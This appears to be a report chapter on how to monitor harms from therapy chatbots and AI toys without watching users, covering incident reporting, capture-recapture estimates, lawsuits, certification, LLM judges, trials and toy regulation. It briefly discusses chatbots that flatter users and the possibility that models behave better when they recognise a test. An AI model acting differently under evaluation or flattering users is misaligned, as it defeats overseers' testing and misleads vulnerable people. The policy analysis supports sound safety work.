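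None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event, and about a third gave no date. In 73 percent, nobody had recorded whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43 percent of reports on medical devices in general. Two reports concerned deaths, and in both the reporter had no reason to think the device was responsible.

Part of the problem is that the reporting form covers malfunctions, injuries and deaths, but an AI device can work as designed and still perform badly for one group of patients. The same would be true of a therapy chatbot that flatters its users, so a clinician who wanted to report it would have no malfunction to describe.

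In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) checked 903 AI devices against the FDA's reports and manufacturers' safety notices from 18 European countries. Of the 43 devices that had been recalled, 22 appeared in neither source. The researchers searched by device and manufacturer name, so they may have missed some reports. Even so, someone evidently found many of these faults by means other than these reports.

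### How aviation encourages reports

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but no system passed the warning on to other airlines.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, was a response to this gap. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can use it to report dangerous situations, including their own mistakes. Several features encourage them:

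- NASA runs the system and has no power to punish pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which does have that power, pays for it.
- NASA's analysts can telephone the reporter with questions. They then remove names and other identifying details, and send back the part of the form that identifies the reporter.
- The FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone, except where they concern accidents or crimes. A pilot who broke a rule by accident and reported it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of the mistake in another way.
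- NASA issues safety alerts and a monthly newsletter, so reporters can see that someone uses what they send.

An independent body could offer clinicians and engineers similar terms. A therapist who recommended a chatbot that later harmed a client has a reason to keep quiet, as does an employee who noticed a fault and did nothing. A follow-up telephone call would also help fill in missing details. In one FDA report that Babic and colleagues quote, the manufacturer tried several times to reach the user and got no reply. A user might be more willing to talk to a neutral analyst than to the company.

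Immunity would do less for users and families, who are more likely to fear shame, a visit from the police or the loss of their children than a fine. They would want the body to promise not to pass on their reports, but it could not easily keep that promise if a report described child abuse. Removing names also protects a therapy client less than a pilot, because her story may identify her. The body could publish only a short description of what the chatbot did and keep her story confidential.

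A reporting system designed for learning from incidents may also frustrate people who want someone held responsible. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) points out that proposals for AI reporting have conflicting designs and goals. If the body collecting reports returned or destroyed every name, a family seeking compensation could not use its records. Aviation avoids much of this conflict by investigating accidents separately, and an AI reporting system could do the same with deaths.

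### Estimating what two sources missed

Two incomplete sources can sometimes reveal how much both have missed. Suppose families report 60 cases in which a chatbot made someone's delusions worse, clinicians report 40, and 12 cases appear in both sets. Biologists use the same reasoning to count fish in a lake:

1. Families reported 12 of the clinicians' 40 cases, or 30 percent.
2. If families reported the same share of all cases, their 60 reports are 30 percent of the total. The total is therefore 60/0.3, or 200. The usual way to write this is 60 × 40 / 12 = 200.
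3. The two sources together contain 60 + 40 − 12 = 88 separate cases.
4. The remaining 112 cases were never reported.

An overlap of 12 is small, so chance alone could put the true total anywhere from about 120 to 265. A more serious problem is that the calculation assumes the two sources are independent, meaning that a clinician's report makes a family report neither more nor less likely.

A psychiatrist who reports a case may well encourage the parents to report it too. Suppose there are 400 cases. Independent reporting would produce an overlap of about 60 × 40 / 400 = 6. If encouragement raises the overlap to 12, the formula gives 60 × 40 / 12 = 200, half the true number.

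The formula can also overestimate the number of cases. Families might mostly report children who live with them, while clinicians mostly report adults who live alone. If there were 120 real cases, two independent sources would have about 20 in common. If they share only 12 because they see different people, the formula again gives 200, which is far too high. The figures 60, 40 and 12 don't show which situation is the real one. A third source, such as complaints to the provider, would help statisticians detect some kinds of dependence.

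Even if the two sources were perfectly independent, the estimate would omit cases that could never appear in either one. If another 1,000 users were content with a harmful dependence that no family member or clinician knew about, the estimate would still be 200.

Privacy adds a practical difficulty, because an analyst has to recognise when two reports describe the same person. If reports carry no names and a third of them lack a date, the analyst could easily miss some matches. Missing three of the 12 would raise the estimate from 200 to 267.

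In the data from Ren and colleagues, the FDA's reports flagged 52 devices, the European notices flagged 41, and 16 appeared in both. The formula gives 52 × 41 / 16, or about 133 devices with problems, of which 56 appear in neither source. But manufacturers write the European notices and must also report to the FDA, so a diligent company's devices will tend to appear in both, which makes the estimate too low. The estimate would instead be too high if the FDA's reports caught problems more often in devices never sold in Europe, which can't have a European notice. The 22 recalled devices that appeared in neither source are firmer evidence, because counting them doesn't require assuming that the sources are independent.

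### Conversations that users donate

Users can also give researchers their conversations without reporting any harm. In *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026) studied ChatGPT and Gemini histories from 2,626 people in the United States who chose to share them through a data company for payment. The histories contained more than 1.1 million user messages from July to October 2025. The researchers received the histories without direct identifiers and looked for signs of difficulty, such as a user repeating a question.

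Donated chat histories let researchers follow one person over several months, which Anthropic's privacy restrictions prevented Sharma and colleagues from doing. A researcher could check, for example, whether someone mentions friends less often over time. People who donate old conversations also wrote them without expecting a researcher to read them, unlike people who agree in advance to have their chats reviewed.

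However, the donors are probably atypical for the same reasons as volunteers for human review. Toddlers and users who have died cannot donate, though relatives may do so for them, as Rottenberg's family in effect did when a psychologist read her log.

The samples are also small enough that they are likely to miss rare harms. If a harm affected one user in 10,000, a study of 2,626 typical users would have a 77 percent chance of including no one affected. Researchers could instead ask for conversations from people who believe a chatbot harmed them. They would learn much more about how the harm develops, but not how common it is.

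### Records that lawsuits disclose

A lawsuit can reveal evidence that a user could not have donated because only the company had it. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents found his ChatGPT conversations on his phone and sued OpenAI that August. According to their complaint, the company's software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. The conversations could show what the chatbot said to him, but the flags are relevant to what the company could have known and done.

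Each side in a lawsuit chooses the passages from the chat log that help its case. In the Raine lawsuit, OpenAI responded that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI's count and the plaintiffs' count could both be correct, and a reader would need the whole log to judge how the chatbot had treated him.

Lawsuits are also a very unrepresentative sample of harms. A death is more likely to reach court than gradual dependence on a chatbot, and a family has to find the conversations, suspect the chatbot and hire a lawyer before it can sue. A settlement may then keep any remaining evidence from the public. The number of lawsuits therefore doesn't measure how often chatbots harm people, but a single case can reveal a failure that the provider should look for elsewhere.

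Litigation is easiest to reconcile with privacy when the person harmed, or their family, chooses to disclose one conversation history. By contrast, the New York Times's demand for 20 million conversations exposed people who had no part in the dispute. Even a family's decision may override what the dead person would have wanted. Rottenberg, for example, had hidden her conversations from everyone she knew. If the provider kept no content, the copy on the user's phone may be the only record a court can examine.

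## Certification before release and after updates

Incident reports and lawsuits usually come after the harm. Certification, an outside body's finding that a product meets a stated standard, is an attempt to catch faults earlier. Testers can play the patient or the child themselves, so they don't have to observe anyone's therapy session or bedroom. The argument for relying on certification has four premises:

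1. The tests resemble real use.
2. The product people buy is the product that passed.
3. The product behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.
4. The product does not change afterwards.

If all four premises hold, a provider can safely monitor much less after release. For current therapy chatbots and talking toys, the first is only partly true and the fourth is nearly always false.

### Tests with simulated patients

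A simulated patient is a language model told to play someone with a particular history. It talks to the chatbot, and a judge then scores the transcript against criteria written by clinicians. In one of Grow Therapy's tests of its coaching chatbot, described by Scult and colleagues, the simulated patient asks for help with anxiety and gradually reveals taking extra doses of a prescribed medicine. Other tests check that the chatbot doesn't raise the alarm over low-risk conversations. A new version of the chatbot's instructions has to pass the tests before any client gets it.

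Single-question tests can't detect a danger that builds up slowly. *CAREBench* (2026), a set of child-safety tests for language models, acknowledges this limitation. Even in this format, the models had persistent trouble with questions about relationships and dependence.

Simulated patients also don't behave quite like people. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) compared the two in 60 scenarios. The trained model sent a median of 60 messages per interview when psychiatrists played the patients, but only 16 when the patients were simulated. Only the simulated interviews had a limit, which was 60 messages, but about three quarters of them ended within 21, so the limit explains little of the difference. A tester who used only the simulation would not have known that some interviews would run past 100 messages, long enough that a distressed patient might well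 abandon them.

Writing realistic tests may depend on observing real use. Grow Therapy's psychologists based their test cases partly on patterns they had seen in clients' conversations. A provider that never read conversations would need another way to learn what real use looks like.

### How well automated scores match clinicians

Clinicians can't read thousands of test conversations after every update, so recent tests mostly use a language model as the judge. *VERA-MH* (2026) tests how chatbots respond to suicide risk, *TherapyGym* (2026) scores their skill at cognitive therapy, and *SAFE-Teen* (2026) covers adolescents' mental health. All three compared their AI judge with human raters. They used different measures, so the rows below are not comparable with each other:

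| Test | Agreement among clinicians | Agreement between AI judge and clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| VERA-MH | 0.77, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance | At least 0.77 |
| TherapyGym | 0.59, from a 1986 study of the same rating scale | Average correlation of 0.56 |
| SAFE-Teen | At least two of three agreed on 93% of ratings | 91% of those ratings |

The SAFE-Teen figure is less impressive than it looks. Most of the 612 ratings on which clinicians agreed were about whether a criterion applied to the conversation. The researchers separately report 58 ratings of how well the chatbot did when a criterion applied. The judge's agreement on those was 0.66, where 1 is perfect. If clinicians thought a criterion applied only in those 58 cases, a judge that always answered "does not apply" would also have scored about 91 percent.

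Better questions seem to help a great deal. In an early version of VERA-MH, 15 clinicians and the AI judge rated simulated conversations. When rating how well the chatbot had asked about suicide, the judge matched the clinicians only 41 percent of the time. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) attributes this partly to unclear answer options, which also led the clinicians to disagree with each other. The researchers then narrowed the questions and arranged them as a flow chart.

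Agreement is also higher on broad judgements than on fine ones. Three clinicians in *Training Therapeutic Judges and Multi-Agent Systems for Human-Aligned Mental Health Support* (2026) agreed 96 percent of the time on whether a reply was adequate, although such high agreement would be easy to reach if nearly all the replies were adequate. When clinicians rated diabetes advice in *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), the reliability of a single rater was only 0.27 out of 1 for overall quality and 0.09 for clinical accuracy. A certificate would therefore be more trustworthy if it depended on a few plain questions, such as whether the chatbot asked about suicide, than if it depended on a score for quality.

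An AI judge may also have biases that a provider can exploit. In the psychiatric interviews, the AI rater's scores tended to improve more in scenarios where the trained model had talked for longer. This tendency was weaker in the psychiatrists' scores, though the difference was barely distinguishable from chance. Even if an AI judge agreed perfectly with clinicians, its scores would measure only whether clinicians approved of the replies, not whether patients got better.

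### The Therabot trial

Clinical trials can show whether patients get better. The best-known trial of a generative therapy chatbot tested Therabot, developed by researchers at Dartmouth College. Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau reported the results in March 2025 in *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*. The trial included 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half were randomly assigned to use Therabot for four weeks, while the others stayed on a waiting list.

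Therabot users diagnosed with depression saw their symptoms fall by an average of 51 percent, and those diagnosed with anxiety by 31 percent, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). Some of these people would have improved anyway, but Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that users in all three groups did better than those on the waiting list. A waiting list is an easy comparison to beat, and the trial can't show whether Therabot works better than a self-help book or how much people benefited from simply taking part in a study.

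Trained staff checked all of Therabot's messages after it sent them, and contacted the participant if one was inappropriate, according to The Mental Elf, a website that reviews mental health research. This is the most important detail for certification, because it means the trial tested the chatbot together with its supervisors. If a company sold the same software without the supervisors, it would be selling something the trial had not tested, and the second premise would fail.

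The trial was also too small to rule out uncommon harms. By the rule of three, a harm that affected none of the 106 people who used Therabot could still affect 1 user in 35.

### What toy testers found

The U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, first tested AI toys for its *Toyland Report 2025*. One was Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy. It told the testers where to find knives and matches, explained how to light a match, and talked about sex. Its safeguards worked at first but failed as the conversation went on, according to *Banning AI Toys for Four Years Won't Make Kids Safer* (Hinduja, 2026).

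Gizmodo's *AI Teddy Bear That Talked Fetishes and Knives Is Back* reports that FoloToy withdrew Kumma and returned it to sale after what the company called a full week of review and testing. PIRG tested the bear again in 2026, along with six other toys. This time Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026).

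The maker of the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, sold for children as young as three, had also promised a rigorous review after PIRG's 2025 tests. In 2026 the bunny again gave sexually explicit answers and told testers where to find bleach and plastic bags. Both companies had checked their own work, and parents could not tell which one had succeeded until an outsider retested the toys.

A short test would have missed some of these faults. The filters in the Alilo bunny and in another toy, the GoLabs AI Panda, became less reliable as conversations continued. TherapyGym's test conversations last ten turns, so a therapy chatbot with the same weakness might pass. Testers need to examine the toy itself as well as what it says. A robotic pet called Ropet took photos of a researcher while in a mode that was supposed to prevent this.

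Filters for forbidden topics can miss danger in an innocent subject. *Sen. Gounardes’ Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate* (2026), from the senator's office, quotes a tester who told Miko, a robot for children aged 5 to 10, about jumping off a bunk bed and asked where else to jump from. Miko suggested a tree, a bench, the roof or a window, and added a reminder to be safe. Miko's maker points out that PIRG's 2026 report found its safeguards among the most consistent. The two findings could both be correct, because this tester and PIRG's may have asked about different things.

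PIRG's tests show what a toy can be led to say, but they don't measure how often it says such things to children. The testers were adults looking for faults, and a child may never ask about knives, or may ask in a way no adult would think of.

### Whether the tested product is the one at home

PIRG tests toys that families can buy, which supports the second premise on the day of the test. But the toymaker can later switch to a different language model. *Five biggest toys banned for children in New York* (Giella, 2026) reports that PIRG found FoloToy had become less open about which model runs Kumma. Attestation could reveal a switch if the model ran in sealed hardware.

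A company can deliberately make the third premise false. In 2015 US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. A toymaker could similarly program a toy to recognise a testing laboratory's accounts and behave better when they are used. An AI model might also behave differently during tests without anyone intending it. Joe Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that leading models could often tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use, though not as well as people could. Models that can tell the difference don't necessarily act on it, but the possibility is a good reason to make tests look like ordinary use.

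A more realistic fourth premise is that every important change goes through a test, a practice engineers call change control. A product that never changed would keep its faults. Kumma, for example, is safer because FoloToy changed it.

### Bans, licences, marks and self-declarations

Governments and companies control products in several ways that buyers easily confuse:

| Form | Who decides | Example | Main weakness |
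|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Lawmakers forbid a kind of product | New York's law on chatbot toys | It stops good products as well as bad ones |
| Licence | An authority must approve each product before sale | The FDA's authorisation of medical devices | Companies can describe a product so that it doesn't need one |
| Mark | An outside body approves a product that could be sold without approval | kidSAFE+ on the Miko robot | It covers only what the standard covers |
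| Self-declaration | The maker states that the product meets the rules | The CE mark on many toys in Europe | Nobody independent may have checked |

The CE mark looks like an outsider's approval, but for many toys the manufacturer does the assessment and applies the mark itself.

Miko's kidSAFE+ certification concerns COPPA, the US law on children's online privacy. It does not guarantee that Miko won't advise a child to jump from a window, or that the company has never exposed data. In February 2026, according to Gounardes's office, two US senators identified a public website where anyone could download thousands of records of Miko's interactions with particular children.

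Retailers have begun to issue something like private licences. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reports that Amazon now requires brands to get approval before selling AI toys, and that Walmart blocks children's AI toys that don't meet its certification requirements. Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, reported that Amazon had removed toys from eight brands. These included Alilo, which failed PIRG's tests, but also Curio, whose rocket PIRG credited with strong safeguards. Fairplay wants Amazon to make the approval process transparent, since outsiders don't know how it will work.

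### Rules for therapy chatbots

In the United States, a chatbot marketed as a treatment for depression is normally a medical device and needs the FDA's authorisation. The agency had not yet authorised any generative AI device for mental health when its advisers met to discuss the technology in November 2025. A company can usually avoid the requirement by marketing its chatbot for general wellness instead. General assistants such as ChatGPT usually don't need authorisation either.

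The manufacturer of a medical device that needs FDA authorisation can submit a predetermined change control plan, which lists the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what risks the changes could create. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. A therapy chatbot's plan might allow new wording for crisis messages if the chatbot still passed the same suicide-risk tests. A plan for replacing the language model would be much harder to write, because the replacement could behave differently in ways nobody had listed.

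States have gone further. Scult and colleagues name Illinois, Nevada and Utah among those that restrict or ban AI chatbots in mental healthcare. The three laws, all from 2025, are quite different:

- Illinois bans AI therapy. Licensed therapists may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes, but may not let it conduct therapy or make treatment decisions on its own.
- Nevada forbids companies to offer AI that provides professional mental healthcare, or to claim that their AI can do so.
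- Utah allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI, and restricts advertising and the sale of users' data. It gives some legal protection to providers that file a written policy, which must include testing before release and regularly afterwards.

Utah's approach is the closest to continuing certification, though the provider writes the policy and does the testing. The Illinois ban protects people from untested products sold as therapy, but it could also keep out a product that had done well in a trial. The ban also doesn't stop residents from confiding in a general chatbot that no one has tested as a therapist.

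### Rules for AI toys

California and New York chose temporary bans, both of which start after the 2026 Christmas shopping season. *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology* (Wiener, 2026) describes California's four-year moratorium, which the governor signed in September 2026. From 1 January 2027, it forbids companies to make or sell toys for children under 16 that contain companion chatbots. New York's five-year moratorium covers toys for children aged 12 and under and takes effect on 22 February 2027, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day for each violation.

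By June 2026 there was only a bill at the federal level, and a Maryland proposal to regulate AI toys had failed, according to Pluribus News' *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys*.

The European Union's new toy safety regulation entered into force in January 2026 but does not apply until August 2030, two years after the AI Act's high-risk rules reach toys. It will require manufacturers to assess a toy's dangers before sale, including any relevant risks that a digital toy poses to children's mental health. Each toy will need a digital product passport, an online record that customs officers and buyers can open by scanning a code. An outside body will have to examine some toys, but for many the manufacturer's own assessment will still be enough.

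Hinduja, who studies how young people use technology, argues that a ban will leave researchers knowing as little in 2031 as they do now. He points out that public testing got Kumma withdrawn and audited without a ban. Supporters of a ban can reply that PIRG found the fault only after the bear was on sale, so children were exposed first. More than 150 groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to keep such toys off sale until independent tests show they are safe.

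That demand makes sense only if somebody carries out the tests. New York's bill assigned a task force of state agencies to study the risks during the pause, which partly answers Hinduja. But a task force that only reviews documents won't learn how a four-year-old talks to a doll. To find that out, some children would have to use the toys under supervision during the ban.

### Testing after release without watching homes

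Certification can continue after a product goes on sale if testers use their own accounts and devices. A laboratory could buy a doll from a shop, register it as a family would, and leave it connected so it gets the same updates as the dolls in children's rooms. Actors or recorded voices could play the child. For a therapy chatbot, testers would open ordinary accounts from ordinary internet addresses and spread their conversations over several weeks. The provider should not know which accounts belong to testers, and testers should keep some scripts secret so engineers can't train the model to pass them.

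Test accounts reveal only the harms that testers think to look for. Paid volunteer households could help find others. A few hundred families might agree to let a toy record their conversations for a month, with a button to pause the recording and a chance to delete anything before researchers hear it. The adults would have to tell visitors, and the researchers would have to stop if a child objected. The researchers would need much stricter security than iRobot had when workers leaked pictures from its testers' homes.

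Families who know about the recording may behave differently, and the sample would be small. If 300 volunteer households had no serious problem, up to 1 percent of similar households could still have one, which would be 1,000 homes for a toy in 100,000. The recordings are more useful for showing how children talk to the toy. Testers could use them to write new scripts, which would improve the tests for other families.

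Testers should retest after each update, but how much they test can depend on the change. A new song for the doll needs very little testing, while a new language model, filter, memory setting or system prompt needs the full set, because Grow Therapy's experience shows that memory alone can affect how readily a coach takes the client's side. Small declines are hard to detect. If the old version failed 30 of 1,000 tests and the new one fails 45, the difference could still be chance, so the testers should run more conversations before approving the update.

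The rules could let a toymaker block a topic immediately and test the change afterwards. If a doll has started to explain how to light matches, the toymaker shouldn't have to wait three weeks for a laboratory to test the fix. But even a more cautious filter can do harm, as Grow Therapy's needless crisis alerts did.

A certificate also needs an expiry date because children's slang changes, users find new ways around filters, and suppliers retire the models that toys depend on. A certificate could last a year, or end sooner if the provider changed the model without a retest. Once it lapsed, a doll could still play stored songs but no longer hold open conversations. Switching off a therapy chatbot overnight could hurt the people who rely on it, so its provider might keep the last approved version running for a few months while clients made other arrangements.

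### Cost, narrow tests and paid auditors

Repeated testing is expensive, which favours large companies. If three clinicians each spent ten minutes on every conversation in a 1,000-conversation test, testing an update would take 500 hours of their time. If an AI judge scored all the conversations and the clinicians checked only 100, they would need 50 hours. Small companies that use the same model could also share the cost of testing it, though each would still have to test its own instructions and filters. A company that can't afford even this can update its product less often.

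Critics can also object that companies will learn to pass the test and neglect everything else. Keeping the test scripts secret reduces this problem but doesn't solve it, because a test of suicide risk doesn't measure flattery. Certifiers should state exactly what they tested and add tests when complaints or incident reports reveal a new harm. A certificate can justify less monitoring only for the harms it covers.

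The most serious objection is that an auditor who depends on a company for income has a reason to pass its products. Economists led by Esther Duflo tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had been choosing and paying their own pollution auditors. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. Toymakers could likewise pay into a fund, and a regulator could choose the laboratory that certifies their AI. A second laboratory could repeat some of the test conversations to check the first one's results, and neither would need recordings from a child's bedroom.
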